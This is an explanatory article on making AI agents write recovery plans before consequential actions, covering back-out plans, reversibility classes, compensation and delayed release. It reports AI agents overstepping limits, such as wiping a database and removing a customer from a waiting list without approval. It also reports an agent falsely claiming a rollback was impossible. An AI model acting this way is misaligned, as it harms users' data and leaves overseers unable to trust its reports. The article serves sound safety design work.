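# Recovery plans written in advance as a condition for consequential actions by AI systems

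## What a recovery plan contains and why it is written before the action

A recovery plan, written before a change to a computer system, sets out how people will know whether the change worked, how they will reverse it if it did not, and who takes over if the reversal fails. Engineers have written such plans for decades, but the proposal to require them of AI agents is newer. An agent is an AI model that acts on outside systems through tools, by running commands, querying databases and calling other programs' interfaces. Many agents only read data, but one with write access can also delete a customer record, shut down a server or pay an invoice, faster than anyone can watch. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*).

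The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises Australians on cyber security, described a less dramatic case in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user what the user had asked for (ASD, 2026). The user had not approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. This was a consequential action, meaning one that changes something outside the agent and would, if wrong, cause a loss of money, data, service or safety. Sending an e-mail may be consequential, but drafting one or reading a log is not.

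Under the proposed safeguard, an agent must state four things before it takes a consequential action. Software between the agent and its tools, called a gate, can enforce this by allowing, refusing or escalating each action.

### The four fields

The *prior state* is the condition of everything the action will change, recorded so that someone can restore it. The *success signal* is a measurement, chosen beforehand, that shows whether the action did what it was meant to. The *rollback trigger* is a condition, also chosen beforehand, under which the agent reverses the action without further debate. The *handoff owner* is the named person or team that takes over when the agent cannot recover.

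Take an online shop that keeps each customer's postal address in a single text field. The shop wants separate fields for street, postcode and town, and an agent is to move the customer table to the new layout at two in the morning, when few people buy anything. The shop stays open throughout. With invented figures, the completed plan might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Move the customer table (412,000 rows) from layout 7 to layout 8. Start Sunday, 02:00. |
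| Also affected | Checkout, order e-mails, the 05:00 export of addresses to the courier. |
| Prior state | Snapshot of the table at 01:00, with a trial restore on a spare server by 01:30; shop software version 3.14, which reads layout 7. |
| Later changes | A separate log keeps every registration and customer edit from 01:00 on. |
| Success signal | No rows missing; 1,000 addresses drawn at random match the old ones; checkout errors below 0.5% for 30 minutes (usual rate 0.2%). |
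| Rollback trigger | Any row missing, or checkout errors above 2% for 5 minutes, or no monitoring data for 5 minutes, or no success signal by 03:30. |
| Rollback | Stop the agent's writes, restore the snapshot, replay the log, restart version 3.14. About 25 minutes. |
| Irreversible | Parcels sent to a garbled address. Hold the courier export until the success signal appears. |
| Handoff owner | Tom Reid, database engineer on call, by pager; has authority to stop the agent and close the shop. |
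| Handoff condition | The rollback fails or takes longer than 40 minutes. |

Only four of the ten lines are required fields, but those four would be of little use without the others. The log of later changes is needed because customers keep registering while the agent works, and restoring the snapshot alone would erase their registrations. Amazon Web Services' *Migration Rollback Strategies* pairs snapshots with a replay of later transactions for this reason, but still warns of possible data loss and long restore times.

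The checkout error rate can also fall between the success signal and the trigger. A rate of 1% satisfies neither, and without the 03:30 deadline the agent could leave the system in that state until morning. The clause about missing monitoring data follows a rule from Agent Zone, an anonymous website with operating notes for agents, that a team should treat losing sight of the system as a reason to reverse the change.

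### Back-out plans and the practices around them

The recovery plan's direct ancestor is the back-out plan used in IT change management. BCMpedia's *Back-Out Plan*, an entry in a business continuity glossary, defines it as a plan for all the actions needed to restore service if a change fails or partly fails. The reversal may be full or partial. ISO 20000, the international standard for managing IT services, requires organisations to plan a procedure for remedying failed changes, according to the training company Advisera, and ITIL, widely used guidance on the same subject, recommends one.

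The contents of such a plan are fairly settled. The University of Strathclyde's *Rollout and backout plans* calls for a list of the steps, any special snapshots or backups, the tests that will confirm the service works again, and the expected duration. If nobody can back the change out, staff must state this plainly in the plan and describe the extra testing or other precautions.

A plan can have all the right headings but no usable trigger and only a partial copy of the prior state. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Deployment, Installation, Back-Out, and Rollback Guide* (2023) covers a billing patch for 130 installations of the department's health records system. Its headings include back-out strategy, criteria, authority and verification, which nearly match the four fields. The entry under criteria is "to be determined", based on how the patch behaves once installed. Three groups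 decide whether to back out, but the order comes from a different list of four. Installers must save a backup first, but according to the installation steps, this backup will not return the system to its condition before the patch. Anything beyond the program routines has to be fixed with a further patch.

Cloud providers took up the same practice. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* (2023) tells customers to plan either a return to a known good state or a repair in the live system. In one of its examples of bad practice, a routine change leaves part of a network unreachable, and it stays unreachable while the team debates whether to reverse everything or fix the one part. The guidance also tells teams that identify changes they cannot roll back to "apply due diligence prior to committing the change". How much checking an action needs beforehand therefore depends partly on how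 easily it can be undone. The later wording, which Cloudaware's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* reproduces, omits that sentence but is stricter in requiring teams to document and test the plan before they deploy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) restates the older idea for agents, holding that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it warrants before execution.

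Site reliability engineering (SRE), which began at Google more than twenty years ago, is the discipline of running large software services, including their changes and incidents. Its practitioners set a numerical target for each service, called a service-level objective. For the shop, the target might be that 99.9% of checkouts succeed over a month. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. At 200,000 checkouts a month, the shop can have 200 failures and still meet its target, and a team that has used up its error budget will usually hold off on risky changes. These numbers are well suited to serve as success signals and triggers because they are already being measured. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent that Google's engineers now also run, called AI Operator, which carries out repairs alone in minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical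 operations. The engineers require every interface open to agents to support a dry run, a simulated execution that reports what an action would change without changing it. Agents' changes pass through a control plane, the general name for systems that configure and repair other systems rather than serve users.

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks and databases in files that a tool uses to build or change them. Engineers keep the successive versions of these files, so much of the prior state is recorded with almost no extra work. To reverse a network change, an engineer restores the old file and runs the tool again. A team that makes changes by hand has no such record, which is why the Cloudaware text lists manual updates among its bad practices. But the files describe the structure of a database and don't include its data. In the shop's case, they would rebuild the customer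 table with the old columns but no customers, so the snapshot is needed to restore the data.

### Rollback, compensation and fix-forward

Rollback means returning a system to its recorded prior state, usually the last known good version, which is the most recent one that people believe works. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for a rollback: there must be a full record of the prior state, the agent must have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The shop's table can meet all three while the courier export is on hold, but not after a parcel has left for the wrong town.

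The parcel calls for compensation, a further action that offsets an effect nobody can reverse exactly. The shop can send a second parcel or refund the first. Accounting uses compensation by design. Reversing an entry in SAP, a business accounting system, leaves both the entry and its reversal in the ledger, according to the documentation of *Revoco*, an open-source package that adds undo to agents' actions. The package therefore never classes a financial posting as exactly reversible. Compensation can also fail, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. For example, the refund may be rejected because the card is closed.

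Fix-forward repairs the fault with a new change instead of restoring the old state. If 300 addresses come out wrong because they never had a postcode, a short script to correct them would be quicker than moving 412,000 rows back, and it would not disturb anyone else. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect fix-forward to become more common as AI writes more code, because when dozens of changes are made in quick succession, returning to the last known good version may also remove security patches that arrived in between. AWS's migration guidance recommends rolling back when a critical fault affects the whole system and the repair time is long or unknown, and fixing forward when the fault is minor.

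An agent that is confident in its next patch will always be inclined to fix forward, so somebody has to decide beforehand when it may do so. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) lets agents prepare rollback plans and patches but leaves the choice between them to people, because it treats that choice as a decision to accept risk. The shop's plan uses the simplest rule, which is to forbid fixing forward once a trigger has fired. On the figures above, that rule could force the shop into a full rollback because of 300 addresses, if the checkout errors were bad enough.

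"Rollback" can also mean restoring an earlier version of the agent's own instructions, permissions and limits, as in AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*. That may stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but it does not undo the agent's changes to the customer table.

### Why the plan comes first

The simplest reason to write the plan first is that the prior state may no longer exist after the action. *Revoco* takes its snapshot beforehand on the grounds that a plan built later can record what changed but not what to restore. Its developer has specified 91 operations in systems ranging from payroll to cloud storage, and 39 of them are recoverable only because the software captures the old state before writing. These include deleting a branch of program code and overwriting a supplier's bank details. The figures come from one developer's specifications,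 not a count of real accidents. The argument hardly depends on the exact fraction, though, because when a system keeps no history, an old value can be restored only if someone saved it before it was overwritten.

People also judge a course of action less well once they have started on it. AWS's migration guidance warns of the "just one more fix" trap, in which a team keeps extending an outage because the next repair always looks like the last one needed. It recommends that the team set a time limit before the migration and roll back if it cannot state the problem and how to solve it within that limit. The guidance says the exact length matters less than having a limit. The University of Edinburgh's *What would you do if something went wrong* (2020) recommends a rollback plan for the same reason, so that nobody has to work out a response after the failure. Both sources offer practitioners'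 advice, not experimental evidence, though the pattern is close to what psychologists call escalation of commitment. The Edinburgh piece also allows exceptions, since some faults surface too late for a rollback and some are tolerable.

Whether agents share this human weakness is an open question, but they have shown a related one. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how Google's Gemini command-line agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved a user's files one by one into the nonexistent folder, destroying them. When asked to undo this, it looked for the files in a location that had never existed. In another case Vanlightly describes, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database and then told the owner that a rollback was impossible. The owner tried one anyway and recovered the data. Two anecdotes from 2025 are little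 evidence of how often newer agents fail like this, but they show that an agent improvising a repair can rely on the same false beliefs about the system that led it to cause the damage. A snapshot and a trigger fixed at 01:30, by contrast, do not depend on what the agent believes at 02:45.

Finally, writing the plan before the action lets someone else check it first. In *What Are Best Practices for MOP Backout Plans* (2016), a post on a ServiceNow forum, a change manager complains that staff submit back-out plans that say only "restore from backup". The manager cannot assess such a plan, and no colleague could follow it if the author became unavailable halfway through. Writing the plan also helps its author. GitLab's *Rollout Plan Process for Development* holds that writing a rollout plan is often more valuable than the plan itself, because it exposes problems while they are still easy to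 fix.

Testing a written claim about recovery can also show early that the claim is false. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, in several situations. It worked for an ordinary commit. When a merge of two lines of work was pending, it restored the files but not the markers of the unfinished merge. The instruction was specific enough to test, so they could discover that it lacked a condition.

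An agent can write its recovery plan minutes before acting, and probably should, because a plan drawn up weeks ahead can refer to a server that has since been replaced or a person who has left. If the agent then decides on a different action, the old approval should not carry over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, similarly separates a plan from permission to execute it, and may require a fresh check if the plan changes after approval.

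### The closest published versions

No single published standard calls for all four of these fields. The requirement combines existing practices, and each part has its own closest source.

The source for the prior state is *Revoco*, which makes the undo plan an input to the decision on whether the action may go ahead. The source for the success signal and the trigger is *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of automated IT operations. It calls for explicit conditions on the health of the service after a change and for rollback when those conditions fail. It adds that a successful reply from a tool does not show that the service recovered. Ordinary deployment practice already includes both a success signal and a trigger. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* advises teams to define success and failure criteria beforehand and to reverse a change automatically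 when it meets the failure criteria.

The handoff owner is the part of the plan closest to a rule in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), that a named person or role owns each consequential decision. If that person cannot stop, revise or narrow the action, the organisation should give them that authority before making them accountable. The plan therefore gives Tom Reid the power to close the shop.

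Two sources come close to describing a full recovery plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* defines a plan as a set of steps with dependencies and preconditions, together with rules for recovery, compensation, escalation and termination. Its worked example is looser, with a failure policy that amounts to one retry, a fallback provider and "human-escalation", and no human named. Agent Zone, an anonymous set of notes with little authority, requires a rollback plan for every change request before execution begins. Governments have so far asked for the parts of such a plan as general controls. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance issued with partner agencies abroad, recommends human approval for decision-making steps, reversibility after a task has run, and policies that define who owns the risk.

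## Judging in advance whether an action can be undone

The shop's plan has a line for effects that nobody can reverse, and somebody has to decide what belongs there before the agent starts. This is quick for one database table and one courier, but an agent with several hundred tools needs a systematic method. Researchers in automated planning, the search for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, have precisely defined the question of whether an action can be undone.

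### The definition from planning theory

Planners describe a state as a set of facts, such as "customer 12 has postcode 4058". An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. If s is the state before action a, then a[s] is the state after it. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, count an action as reversible if other actions can bring back the original state. Formally, a is reversible over a set of states S if, for every s in S where a is possible, some sequence of actions π satisfies

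π[a[s]] = s.

The sequence may differ between states. If a single sequence π works for every state in S, the action is *uniformly* reversible, and π is its reverse plan.

This distinction is the formal reason for recording the prior state first. Suppose the agent sets customer 12's postcode to 4051. If the old value was 4058, setting it back to 4058 restores the state, and the same can be done for any other old value, so the action is reversible. But it is not uniformly reversible. Two databases that differed only in this postcode, with 4058 in one and 4001 in the other, are identical after the change, so no fixed sequence of steps can restore both.

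*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, a 2026 workshop paper by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, points out that loading any package onto a truck can always be reversed by unloading it from the same truck at the same place. The paper also restates an earlier result that one reverse plan works from every starting state only if the action and its reversal touch nothing beyond what the action's preconditions already specify. For example, a call that changes a postcode from 4058 to 4051, and fails if the old value is anything else, contains the information needed to undo it. If the call just sets the postcode to 4051, undoing it requires a saved copy of the old value.

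Whether an action is reversible under this definition also depends on the actions available. If only a database administrator can restore a deleted row, the deletion is reversible for the administrator but not for an agent without that permission. Reversibility also depends on what the state includes. If the state includes the fact that a customer has read a message, the agent has no action that can undo it.

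Working out from first principles whether an action can be undone is hard even in theory. In their 2020 paper, Morak and colleagues showed that looking for a reverse plan of limited length is harder than ordinary planning with plans of limited length, and they offered incomplete algorithms that find reverse plans for only some states. Their 2026 paper covers general actions, such as "load any package onto any truck", and shows that no algorithm can settle every case if the condition on the starting states may be an arbitrary logical formula. With a fixed set of objects the problem becomes solvable, but the memory required can grow exponentially. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, covers actions with uncertain outcomes, which are normal when calling someone else's server. Real tools also rarely come with a complete formal description,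 so the schemes people have built for agents rely on hand-written judgments about each tool.

### Five classes for tool calls

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, which people declare beforehand and software looks up before each call. The examples in the table are labelled as they are in Waghmare and Sufi's own tool registry.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
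|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Act | Read rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Act, then notify | Commit a change in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a bounded cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Close a browser tab |
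| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Never act alone | Run a write query on a database |

R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials, availability or physical objects. An agent may not take an R4 action unasked, but a person may still authorise one.

R1 is the class for actions that can be rolled back exactly, so it requires all three conditions from the previous section, which match the main points of the formal definition. The full record lets the agent identify the reverse sequence to use, the authority to restore the old state lets it carry out that sequence, and the absence of outside observers keeps the state inside the system. An audit log that lists every old value can meet the first condition while the other two fail.

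A simple database write ranks with the irreversible actions because it takes effect at once and the tool offers no way back to the old values. If the agent's operator saves those values first, the call can be declared R1, provided the declaration covers what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The software must confirm the save before the call goes ahead, and if the save fails, the call falls back to R4. A recovery plan can therefore change an action's class, although Waghmare and Sufi don't allow any saved copy to lower the class of a disclosure.

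A tool's name isn't enough to determine its class, because the tool's effects depend on its arguments. The scheme therefore starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only for narrow forms that a rule explicitly describes. Starting with SELECT, the database command for reading, isn't enough to lower a query's class, because the query can call a function that writes. An unknown tool gets R4. Arguments are easy to overlook. An AI assistant that helped with the classification proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, and missed an option that makes the tool write its output to a file.

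A call's class depends on both what it does and who receives the content. Under the scheme, deliberately delivering content to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete the message later. The class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Once the agent has read data in a session, the software raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. A call that was acceptable earlier in a session may therefore need a person's approval later.

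Actions that trigger incidental notifications are harder to classify. If the shop's agent moves a delivery date and the system automatically e-mails the customer, the scheme classifies the action by whether someone can move the date back. Waghmare and Sufi concede that a reviewer who counts the e-mail would choose a higher class. The e-mail should probably count for a recovery plan, because moving the date back leaves the customer with a false message.

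Even complete knowledge of the call may not be enough to judge whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost text from a richer editor and recovered text from a page that saved every keystroke locally. The results show that "close tab" can't be assigned to a single reversibility class. They don't show that one browser is better than another, because the browsers ran under different conditions.

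### The registry and the tools' own annotations

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Of these tools, 333 have no effect, 31 are restorable, 18 are compensable, 39 are hard to recover and 115 are irreversible. Among the 203 that change something, about 15% allow an exact rollback and 57% allow no recovery. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. The figures don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions, because agents may use some tools constantly and others never.

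MCP lets toolmakers attach hints about whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches the outside world. A gate that could rely on these hints would need no registry. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach outside became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, or about a quarter, the translated class differed from the registry's. It was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33.

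Part of the gap arises because no combination of hints can express "compensable", so all 13 comparable R2 tools were bound to differ. If an agent must ask for approval from R2 upwards, the hints and the registry lead to different requirements for 61 tools. For 41 of them, the agent would have to ask only under the hints, which would take extra time. For the other 20, it would have to ask only under the registry, and ten of those carry a read-only hint although the registry lists them as irreversible. The registry could be wrong, so the 20 are candidates for inspection rather than proven mistakes. Under the protocol, users should distrust the hints unless they trust whoever supplied them.

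Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, leaving two payment tools undecided for lack of evidence about how they work. The ratings matched the registry's own labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. The paper therefore does not treat the 51% match as a measure of accuracy.

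Agreement between Sufi's ratings and the registry varied widely by class. They matched on 28 of 34 tools labelled R0 and 30 of 34 labelled R4, but on only one of the 31 labelled R1. Sufi rated 15 of the other 30 as R2, ten as R3 and five as R4. The overall figure exaggerates the disagreement across the registry because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its actual size would bring agreement to about 74%. But an agent that acts without asking depends heavily on the R1 label, where the ratings almost never agreed. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about outside observers, about who can carry out the recovery and about whether a possible failure should count.

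It seems that people can distinguish harmless actions from ones that can't be undone fairly consistently, but that whether an action is "restorable" depends on the particular deployment. A recovery plan can make this checkable by naming the saved copy, the permission needed to restore it, and the people who must not see the change before it is undone.

### Searching for an undo and scoring it

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach closer to planning theory. Its software looks for a sequence of tool calls that would reverse the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. The search uses a hand-written catalogue of how the tools in a field such as airline booking can reverse or offset one another, along with a snapshot of the current state. The software rebuilds this snapshot at every turn from the database and the calls already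 made, so it doesn't depend on what the agent believes has happened.

The catalogue sorts these relations into five tiers. Its curator gives each entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1, and gives each kind of loss, such as a cancellation fee, a separate weight.

| Tier | Relation | Score of the step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses the call | w | Release an order after putting it on hold |
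| T2 | The call can reverse its own effect while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Change the baggage on the same reservation |
| T3 | A further call compensates at a loss | w × (1 − loss) | Change flights and pay the price difference |
| T4 | The call uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spend a single-use certificate |
| T5 | The call reaches someone outside | 0 | E-mail a certificate |

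The T1 example is invented, because the airline catalogue has no entry in that tier. Even rebooking a cancelled flight doesn't exactly reverse the cancellation, since the new reservation gets a new number.

For each proposed action, the software starts from the most recent call and works backwards, looking up the possible ways to undo each call and checking their conditions against the snapshot. It ignores catalogue entries that a language model has drafted and no curator has approved. It then combines the remaining steps into candidate undo sequences. The score of a sequence is that of its weakest step:

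score(π) = minimum of the step scores in π.

Suppose the shop's agent wants to put an order on hold and move its courier collection from Thursday to Friday. Releasing the order reverses the hold exactly, so that step scores the full weight the curator has given its entry, 0.95. Moving the collection back incurs a fee. The curator has given this entry a weight of 0.9 and the fee a loss of 0.2, so the step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence takes the lower of the two scores, 0.72. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.80, so the software vetoes the action and gives the courier step as the reason.

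Averaging the steps' scores would have given 0.835 and let the action pass. When the score is the minimum instead, easy reversals can't offset one bad step, and a single irreversible call brings the score to zero. The drawback is that the minimum doesn't account for small losses that accumulate. Ten courier changes that each score 0.81 would pass as easily as one, although the shop would pay ten fees. The software adds up the losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed, so a plan that relies on such a score still needs a limit on the total cost.

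The score also combines how likely the undo is to work with how much is lost in the process. A score of 0.72 can mean a fairly certain undo with a noticeable fee, or a free undo that the curator doubts will work. The score also depends heavily on the values the curator picks. With a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the courier step would score 0.81 and the action would go ahead. Among 979 undo sequences that passed in the tests of Kang and colleagues, 105 scored exactly 0.810, so a threshold of 0.82 would have rejected all 105.

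When a call gets a failing score, the software can be set to refuse it, ask the user for consent or only log it. Refusal may be the wrong response to a legitimate request. The catalogue gives zero to deliveries, outbound messages and transfers to a human agent, so a strict veto on irreversible actions could block the handoff that a recovery plan needs. In the retail tests, the software most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers have every right to request.

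Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis. Their software neither runs it nor simulates the state after the action. If the curator forgets to record that a tool also sends an e-mail, an irreversible action can be approved because its undo sequence looks valid. But a person can read the proposed sequence and find the mistake, which is an advantage over asking a language model whether an action seems safe. The sequence is therefore a useful draft for the rollback line of a plan, once someone has tried it on a copy of the system.

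### The disputed case of e-mail

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes for a different purpose. They want users to be able to change their minds while an agent is working, and they ask what each change would require. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. Irreversible actions can be neither reversed nor compensated for. The name of the first class is slightly confusing, because programmers usually call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file is idempotent in that sense, though it can do harm.

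In this scheme an e-mail is compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would put the same e-mail in R4 if it delivers content to an outsider, and Kang and colleagues would give it a score of zero. The disagreement is mostly about what has to be restored. If the e-mail gives the wrong meeting time, people only need to arrive at the right time, and a correction achieves that. If it lists salaries, a correction cannot make the recipients forget them. For deciding whether an agent may act alone, the stricter classification is the better default, because the looser one assumes that someone has already judged the content to be correctable. A plan can then make exceptions for particular kinds of message and particular recipients.

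Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio for a task, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with twelve tools for reading, four with exact inverses and four others has a ratio of 16/20, or 0.8. They infer that at least a fifth of its actions will on average cause an unavoidable loss if the user changes course, but this holds only if the agent doesn't favour its safer tools. The share would be far lower for an agent that reads a hundred records for every payment, and higher for one that mostly makes payments. The ratio is therefore a quick way to compare two sets of tools, but it is a poor way to judge a particular plan.

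The broader argument is sounder. Once an agent has taken a conflicting action that has no exact inverse, a better model cannot eliminate the work of repairing it. A better model might have waited, but the other remedies are changes to the tools and the order of work. Designers can add a cancel function, make actions reversible by default or move the irreversible steps to the end.

### Compensation within a budget

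If no exact undo exists, a plan can still promise compensation. Computer scientists worked out how to organise this in the 1980s, for a problem that had nothing to do with AI. Databases protect a transaction, a group of changes that must succeed or fail together, by locking the records it uses. A transaction that runs for hours blocks everyone else for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into shorter transactions T1, T2, …, Tn and giving each a compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps succeed, or it runs

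T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1,

so that the steps already taken are offset in reverse order.

Compensation offsets what a step did, but need not restore the old data. In the paper's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. To offset it, the system must subtract one from the current number of reservations rather than restore the old number, because other customers have booked in the meantime. The drawback of releasing the locks early is that others can see and act on half-finished work.

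Garcia-Molina and Salem's paper already has the main features of a recovery plan for irreversible steps. The system receives the compensation for each step by the time that step takes effect, so nobody has to invent it after a failure. The last step may need no compensation if the saga ends with it, which suggests putting the one irreversible action last. Garcia-Molina and Salem also considered that a compensation might fail because of a fault in its own code. Running it again would probably hit the same fault, so they suggested preparing an alternative version or calling a programmer. They admitted that manual intervention was inelegant, but it was practical, and other work can continue while the programmer looks for the fault because the saga holds no locks.

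Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, guidance for software designers, adds that each compensating step should be idempotent, so that the system can safely repeat it after an interruption. "Refund order 77 in full unless it has already been refunded" meets this test, but repeating "pay the customer £40" could pay the customer twice. The guidance also warns that compensation depends on the application and is hard to generalise. A catalogue of tools can show that a refund is available, but someone who knows the business has to judge whether it is enough.

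*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the saga idea to groups of agents. In its travel example, one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. If the flight booking fails, an ordinary system may leave the hotel booking in place because neither agent tracks the connection between them. SagaLLM records which operations depend on which, and under what conditions, and uses that record to decide which ones to compensate for. It also stores what each compensation needs to run. According to Kang and colleagues, a language model writes the compensations in this design as it builds the workflow, whereas in 1987 a programmer wrote them. This saves work but adds text that someone has to check. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) builds the principle into a definition, under which a task's effects become final only if the agent has met the required conditions, and otherwise the system rolls them back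 or compensates for them.

Compensation suits payments best, because the harm can be measured in money. But a payment can change class while the agent is working. The shop may be able to cancel a transfer until the bank processes it, and after that have to ask the recipient for the money. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest a stop-payment message for a cheque, while Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible. They can both be right, because a payment can be stopped only before it settles. The registry has a field for such undo windows. If the window closes at 17:00 and the plan doesn't check for success until 18:00, the check comes too late to use the easiest remedy, which is to cancel the transfer.

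For R2 actions, Waghmare and Sufi require a known cost with an upper bound, and allow a pre-approved budget. Suppose sending a replacement parcel costs the shop £6 and the plan allows £300. The agent may then send 50 parcels to doubtful addresses, and must ask before sending the fifty-first. The limit has to apply to the whole task, and the £6 has to account for all of the harm. Having a refund function doesn't show that it does. If the parcel contained medicine, its price would be a poor measure of the harm from losing it.

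Published agent systems give little help with this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found some mechanism for rollback in only 27 of 435 works. It notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own what it has changed. It also describes agents that restart after a crash and repeat a side effect instead of offsetting it, a failure that good compensation has to avoid. The survey proposes linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that if a record later turns out to be wrong, the operator knows which payments to pursue.

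### Soft deletion, delayed release and refusal

Compensation repairs an effect after it occurs, but it is often easier to keep the effect from becoming final. With soft deletion, the agent sets a flag that marks a record as deleted, and the system hides the record but keeps the data for a set time, perhaps 30 days. Zhai and colleagues classify deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible and setting a flag as reversible, so under their scheme soft deletion makes the action reversible. This works only if the agent cannot also permanently delete the hidden data. The plan should state when the system will permanently delete the data, because the planned undo will not work after that date.

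For messages, the equivalent is an outbox. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back everything an agent tries to send until it has finished the task, and makes the agent's local changes in a separate copy of the system. Software then examines the task as a whole. If the result is acceptable, the software applies the local changes to the real system and releases the messages; otherwise it discards both.

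Waiting for the whole task can expose faults that no single step shows. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain a secret access key, summarises them and drafts a message to the team's chat channel. Reading the logs is necessary, summarising is routine and the team expects a message. Only someone who follows the key from the logs through the summary into the message can see the leak. The researchers tested their system on 45 risky tasks, all of which ended in a forbidden effect without protection. Versions of existing defences, which mostly look at one call or one message at a time, stopped 14 beforehand, and the outbox stopped all 45. The developers chose the tasks themselves, so the result shows that the outbox works on the problem it was built for but is weaker evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

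*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines delay with compensation. Its software holds back whatever it can, lets reversible outside effects happen and offsets them if the task fails, and holds irreversible ones until the end. The paper reports that this prevents *correctly classified* irreversible actions from taking effect early. But if someone has wrongly labelled a payment as reversible, the software will send it early, so delay still depends on accurate classification.

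An agent also cannot delay everything. If it needs a price from a supplier before it can place an order, holding the question until the end of the task would stall the task. The plan can split such a task in two, with one check before the agent sends the question and another before it places the order. An outbox is most useful for messages that report or announce something, since the agent rarely needs an answer to those. Once a message has been released, Chen and colleagues' approach offers only an audit trail and whatever compensation exists.

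Disclosure leaves the fewest options for recovery. If an agent publishes the shop's customer list, deleting the page stops new readers but doesn't remove the copies people have already made. The shop can replace a leaked access key, which prevents further use of the old one but doesn't undo any earlier use. It cannot replace its customers' home addresses. An agent's plan for publishing personal data would therefore have an empty rollback line, and under the rules of Waghmare and Sufi the agent must refuse unless a person authorises the action. That person should see the exact content and the list of recipients, since no later check can make up for a mistake in either.

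## Recording the prior state

An agent can restore only what someone has recorded. Infrastructure as code records part of the prior state, but databases and documents need separate copies. In several recent accidents, those copies were lost along with the originals.

### How Terraform keeps track of infrastructure

Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool from HashiCorp, uses two kinds of file. An engineer writes the *configuration*, which describes what should exist. The shop's configuration might declare one database server, called "customers", with 8 GB of memory. When Terraform creates the server, the cloud provider gives it an identifier such as db-4417, and Terraform records in its *state file* that "customers" refers to db-4417. HashiCorp's *State* says the file's main purpose is to store these links. *What Is Terraform State?*, from the competing vendor Pulumi, adds that the file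 holds details of each object and what it depends on.

The *plan* command first reads the real objects listed in the state file to update Terraform's record of them. It then compares this record with the configuration and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The *apply* command makes the changes and records the identifiers of any new objects.

An engineer using Terraform can save a plan, have a colleague read it, and then apply exactly that plan. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was created. Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` creates a new one and prompts the user for confirmation, unless the user has disabled the prompt.

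Trouble starts when the configuration, the state file and the real servers disagree. For the shop's server, the possibilities include these:

| Configuration | State file | What really exists | Terraform's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 GB | db-4417, 8 GB | db-4417, 8 GB | Do nothing |
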